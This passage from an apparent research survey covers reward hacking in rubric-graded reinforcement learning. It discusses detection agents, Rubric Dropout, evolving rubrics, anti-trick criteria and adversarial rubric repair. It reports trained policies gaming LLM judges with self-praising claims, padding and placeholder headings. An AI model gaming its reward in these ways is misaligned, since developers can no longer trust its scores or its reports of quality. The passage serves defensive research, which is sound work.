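The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit spread slowly and the agent's estimate still fell within the range. In the other five runs, it was off by at most 16 steps. The fixed monitor missed half the runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A single answer with a warm closing line looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly all later answers end that way.

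All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while an ordinary judge has many. Because the agent compares early answers with late ones, it can more easily find in a finished log that gaming began at step 68 than detect it while the run is at that step. The agent only reports gaming, so the developer still has to fix it.

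### Scoring on a changing part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tries to make gaming less profitable by changing which criteria count. At each training step, a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, earns nothing. Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if not, $w_k$ its weight and $s_k$ the judge's verdict. The reward is then

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

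The method always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging, and developers can still track the full score.

All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares their scores. If each answer had its own selection, two identical answers could score 1.0 and 0.4 because the first was graded only on criteria it meets and the second on several it fails. Training would then favour the first answer although it is no better.

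Some mathematics suggests why dropout might help. Write $\delta_k$ for an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. The answer's lead over its group is then the sum of $m_k w_k \delta_k$. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability $f$, that lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose an answer leads another by six points, and dropout removes half the criteria at random. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it becomes either six points or zero, with an average of three and a standard deviation of 3. If the lead comes from six criteria, one point each, the average is still three points, but the standard deviation is only about 1.2. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick erratic while keeping the reward for broad improvement fairly steady. The researchers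 offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They tested the method on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how Claude scored the largest model on medicine, using HealthBench's hardest prompts, and on science, using a set of research questions called ResearchQA.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
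| | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

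Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Peak scores changed much less, so a developer who knows when to stop training can get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropout is most useful when regular checks by a stronger judge are too expensive.

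The medical gain may be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of their standard dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. This model averaged 23.2 without dropout. With dropout, it averaged 26.2 in one run, the largest medical improvement in the paper, and 23.1 in the other. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes and at both rates.

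Rubrics often contain repeated criteria, which weaken dropout. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has three criteria that reward saying the injury becomes uncommon after about age five. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one remains and rewards the same sentence. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from the medical setting with repeated runs, where the other pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout by about a point.

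Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. It is also unlikely to help much against a bias unrelated to any criterion, because a judge biased toward self-praise can reward it whichever criteria remain. By Claude's verdicts, when half the criteria were dropped during training, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly gave credit on about 37% of all the medical test criteria, down from 40% without dropout. Claude alone judged the improvement, without any human comparison of the answers.

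### Rubrics that change during training

*CARE* (2026), which updates rubrics during training, distinguishes between two faults that let a policy game a rubric. A criterion with a loophole needs rewriting, while a rubric that doesn't cover a new trick needs another criterion.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) finds missing criteria by comparing the policy's current answers with those of an earlier version. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini examines eight pairs of answers and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns the important ones into weighted criteria, then removes duplicates. The human-written rubrics average 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for scientific ones, and this process adds about eight more.

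In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also discusses how the resulting solid dissolves in acid gets full marks, although the extra chemistry doesn't help the user. Another answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, but gets no credit for it. Comparing the two answers can show that the rubric lacks both a penalty for unhelpful detail and credit for the point about specificity.

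Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let $g_U$ be the average training update under the complete set of criteria, $g_R$ the update under the existing rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The square root depends on the policy, not on the rubric, so the update can stray less when the missing criteria have less total weight. But the proof assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, and adding a criterion tightens the limit only if that criterion belongs in the complete set.

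Adding criteria in this way improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. One test, GPQA-Diamond, has an answer key, but most of the others relied on LLM judges. For the team's own test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers with the original human-written rubrics, so the policy couldn't score higher just by meeting the new criteria.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports, using rubrics that change during training. Before training, a model runs a search for each question and writes criteria based on what it finds. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the whole group of answers and their search results, then adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that a report has found and the rubric doesn't mention, and negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word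 to make the citations look accurate.

To limit the number of criteria, the method discards any that give every answer in the group the same score and keeps those with the widest spread. This reduces the amount of grading, but it also removes the criterion against a fault once every answer contains that fault. That criterion would have given GRPO no training signal at that step anyway, so new criteria have to penalize a trick while some answers still avoid it.

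Favouring criteria with a wide spread may also carry a risk. *Rubric Dropout* tested a method that gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, the method's medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. This small difference could be due to chance, and the method never adds criteria, so the result may not apply to DR Tulu.

In DR Tulu, removing the changing criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is modest compared with the total improvement from reinforcement learning, 11.7 points across four benchmarks. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, but models applied them. The comparison removed the positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't show how much of the two points came from less gaming.

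A fixed rubric can also misdirect an agent whose weights never change. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly improves an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). In each round, a model turns recurring failures into criteria, and the ten most informative criteria guide the next changes. The method keeps a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks.

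| How the harness changed | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No changes | 44.2% |
| Changes without a rubric | 45.8% |
| Changes guided by a fixed rubric | 44.4% |
| Changes guided by a changing rubric | 53.7% |

The fixed rubric kept directing attention to old problems. On code-writing tasks, the agent scored 57.0% with it, compared with 65.1% with no changes. The benchmarks' own evaluators determined these scores, so the gain didn't come just from satisfying the rubric. The experiment shows that outdated guidance can lower scores, but it doesn't show a reduction in gaming, and this comparison used only one model.

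### Criteria against known tricks

Developers can also penalise known tricks. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier project, Rubric Anchors, in which models learned to add claims such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and these claims often convinced the judge. A criterion against self-praise could help because spotting such a claim is much easier than deciding whether the advice is relevant.

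He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, added criteria of this kind when training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the model had tried to fool the judge with stray text and long evaluations of its own answers. After training, it scored 6.7 points higher on a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts, where a response passes only if it meets every criterion. People wrote the prompts and rubrics, and o3-mini graded the responses. However, the team also trained a rubric generator and a better judge, so the 6.7-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the extra criteria.

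The medical experiments described earlier isolate the effect better, and their results are mixed. The suitability criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered more than a quarter of the loss, while Ryu and colleagues' two broad criteria barely helped. Models judged the improvement in both experiments. Extra criteria seem to work best when they describe a specific fault that a yes-or-no verdict can capture, and they do nothing about tricks nobody has noticed yet.

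### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can look for loopholes before a policy has a chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this by having models attack a generated rubric and repair it:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the user, and names its defect.
2. A judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
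3. A quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the defect.
5. The new rubric replaces the old one if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair. It improves existing criteria more than it adds new ones. In one test, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

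Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The best alternative, Zhang and colleagues' method of comparing strong answers, reached 74.0%. In several of the test sets, the better answer is the objectively correct one, so this result doesn't depend entirely on a model's judgment. It is also more encouraging than the result of Roy and colleagues' experiment, where repairs made criteria harder to game but no better at predicting preferences.

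When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repairs. A model asked to criticise a rubric can easily report problems that don't exist, and repairs for these may penalise good answers.

As training rewards, the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. Their lead over Zhang and colleagues' method was often small, such as 78.7 against 78.0 on one benchmark for Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues' rubrics produced a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but the repaired rubrics led by 1.8 points after an adjustment for length. This suggests that less of the repaired rubrics' gain came from padding, but it is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because Yang and colleagues didn't track both a training judge and a reference judge during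 the runs.

GPT-4.1 judged all the training results, while the closely related GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward, so the two may share blind spots. One model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise will survive every round. The results of *ImpossibleRubrics* changed a lot with a different oracle, so the choice of quality judge may matter a great deal. Repairs made before training also can't cover every trick a policy will find over hundreds of steps, so developers may still need to update the rubric later.

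### Paying for a better judge

A better judge gives fewer wrong credits but can cost much more, as GPT-OSS-120B did than GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often each candidate for Mahmoud and colleagues' training judge agreed with the reference panel on the untrained policy's answers, and gives wrong credits as a share of all criteria.

| Judge | Medical agreement | Medical wrong credits | Science agreement | Science wrong credits |
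|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Most of the improvement doesn't require the largest model. GPT-OSS-20B is a sixth of the size of GPT-OSS-120B and wrongly credited almost as few criteria, while the Qwen model, which is somewhat larger than GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly credited about a third of all criteria. Plesner and colleagues also had success with a cheap Gemma judge. In DR Tulu, replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model that the policy started from, reduced the average score after 1,000 steps only from 59.6 to 58.3. The score before reinforcement learning was 53.9.

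These results favour testing several inexpensive judges over buying the most expensive one. Lyu and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit, so checking agreement on ordinary answers isn't enough. A developer should also try known tricks on each candidate and check its verdicts on answers from a partly trained policy, where new tricks would appear.

For some criteria, a program is cheaper and harder to game than any LLM judge. For example, confident wording can't make a word counter accept 300 words as 200. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs wherever they can check a criterion and shows the LLM judge only the context it needs for the rest. Hiding irrelevant text can also keep the judge from seeing an answer's praise of itself, but hiding too much can make the judge less accurate. Sanayei and colleagues' verifier became much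 less accurate without the record of the agent's actions.

A more accurate judge does not fix a rubric's omissions. When the reference panel judged medical answers without the rubric, it mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. An even more accurate judge would probably not have changed this preference much, because the rubrics gave so little weight to errors and padding.
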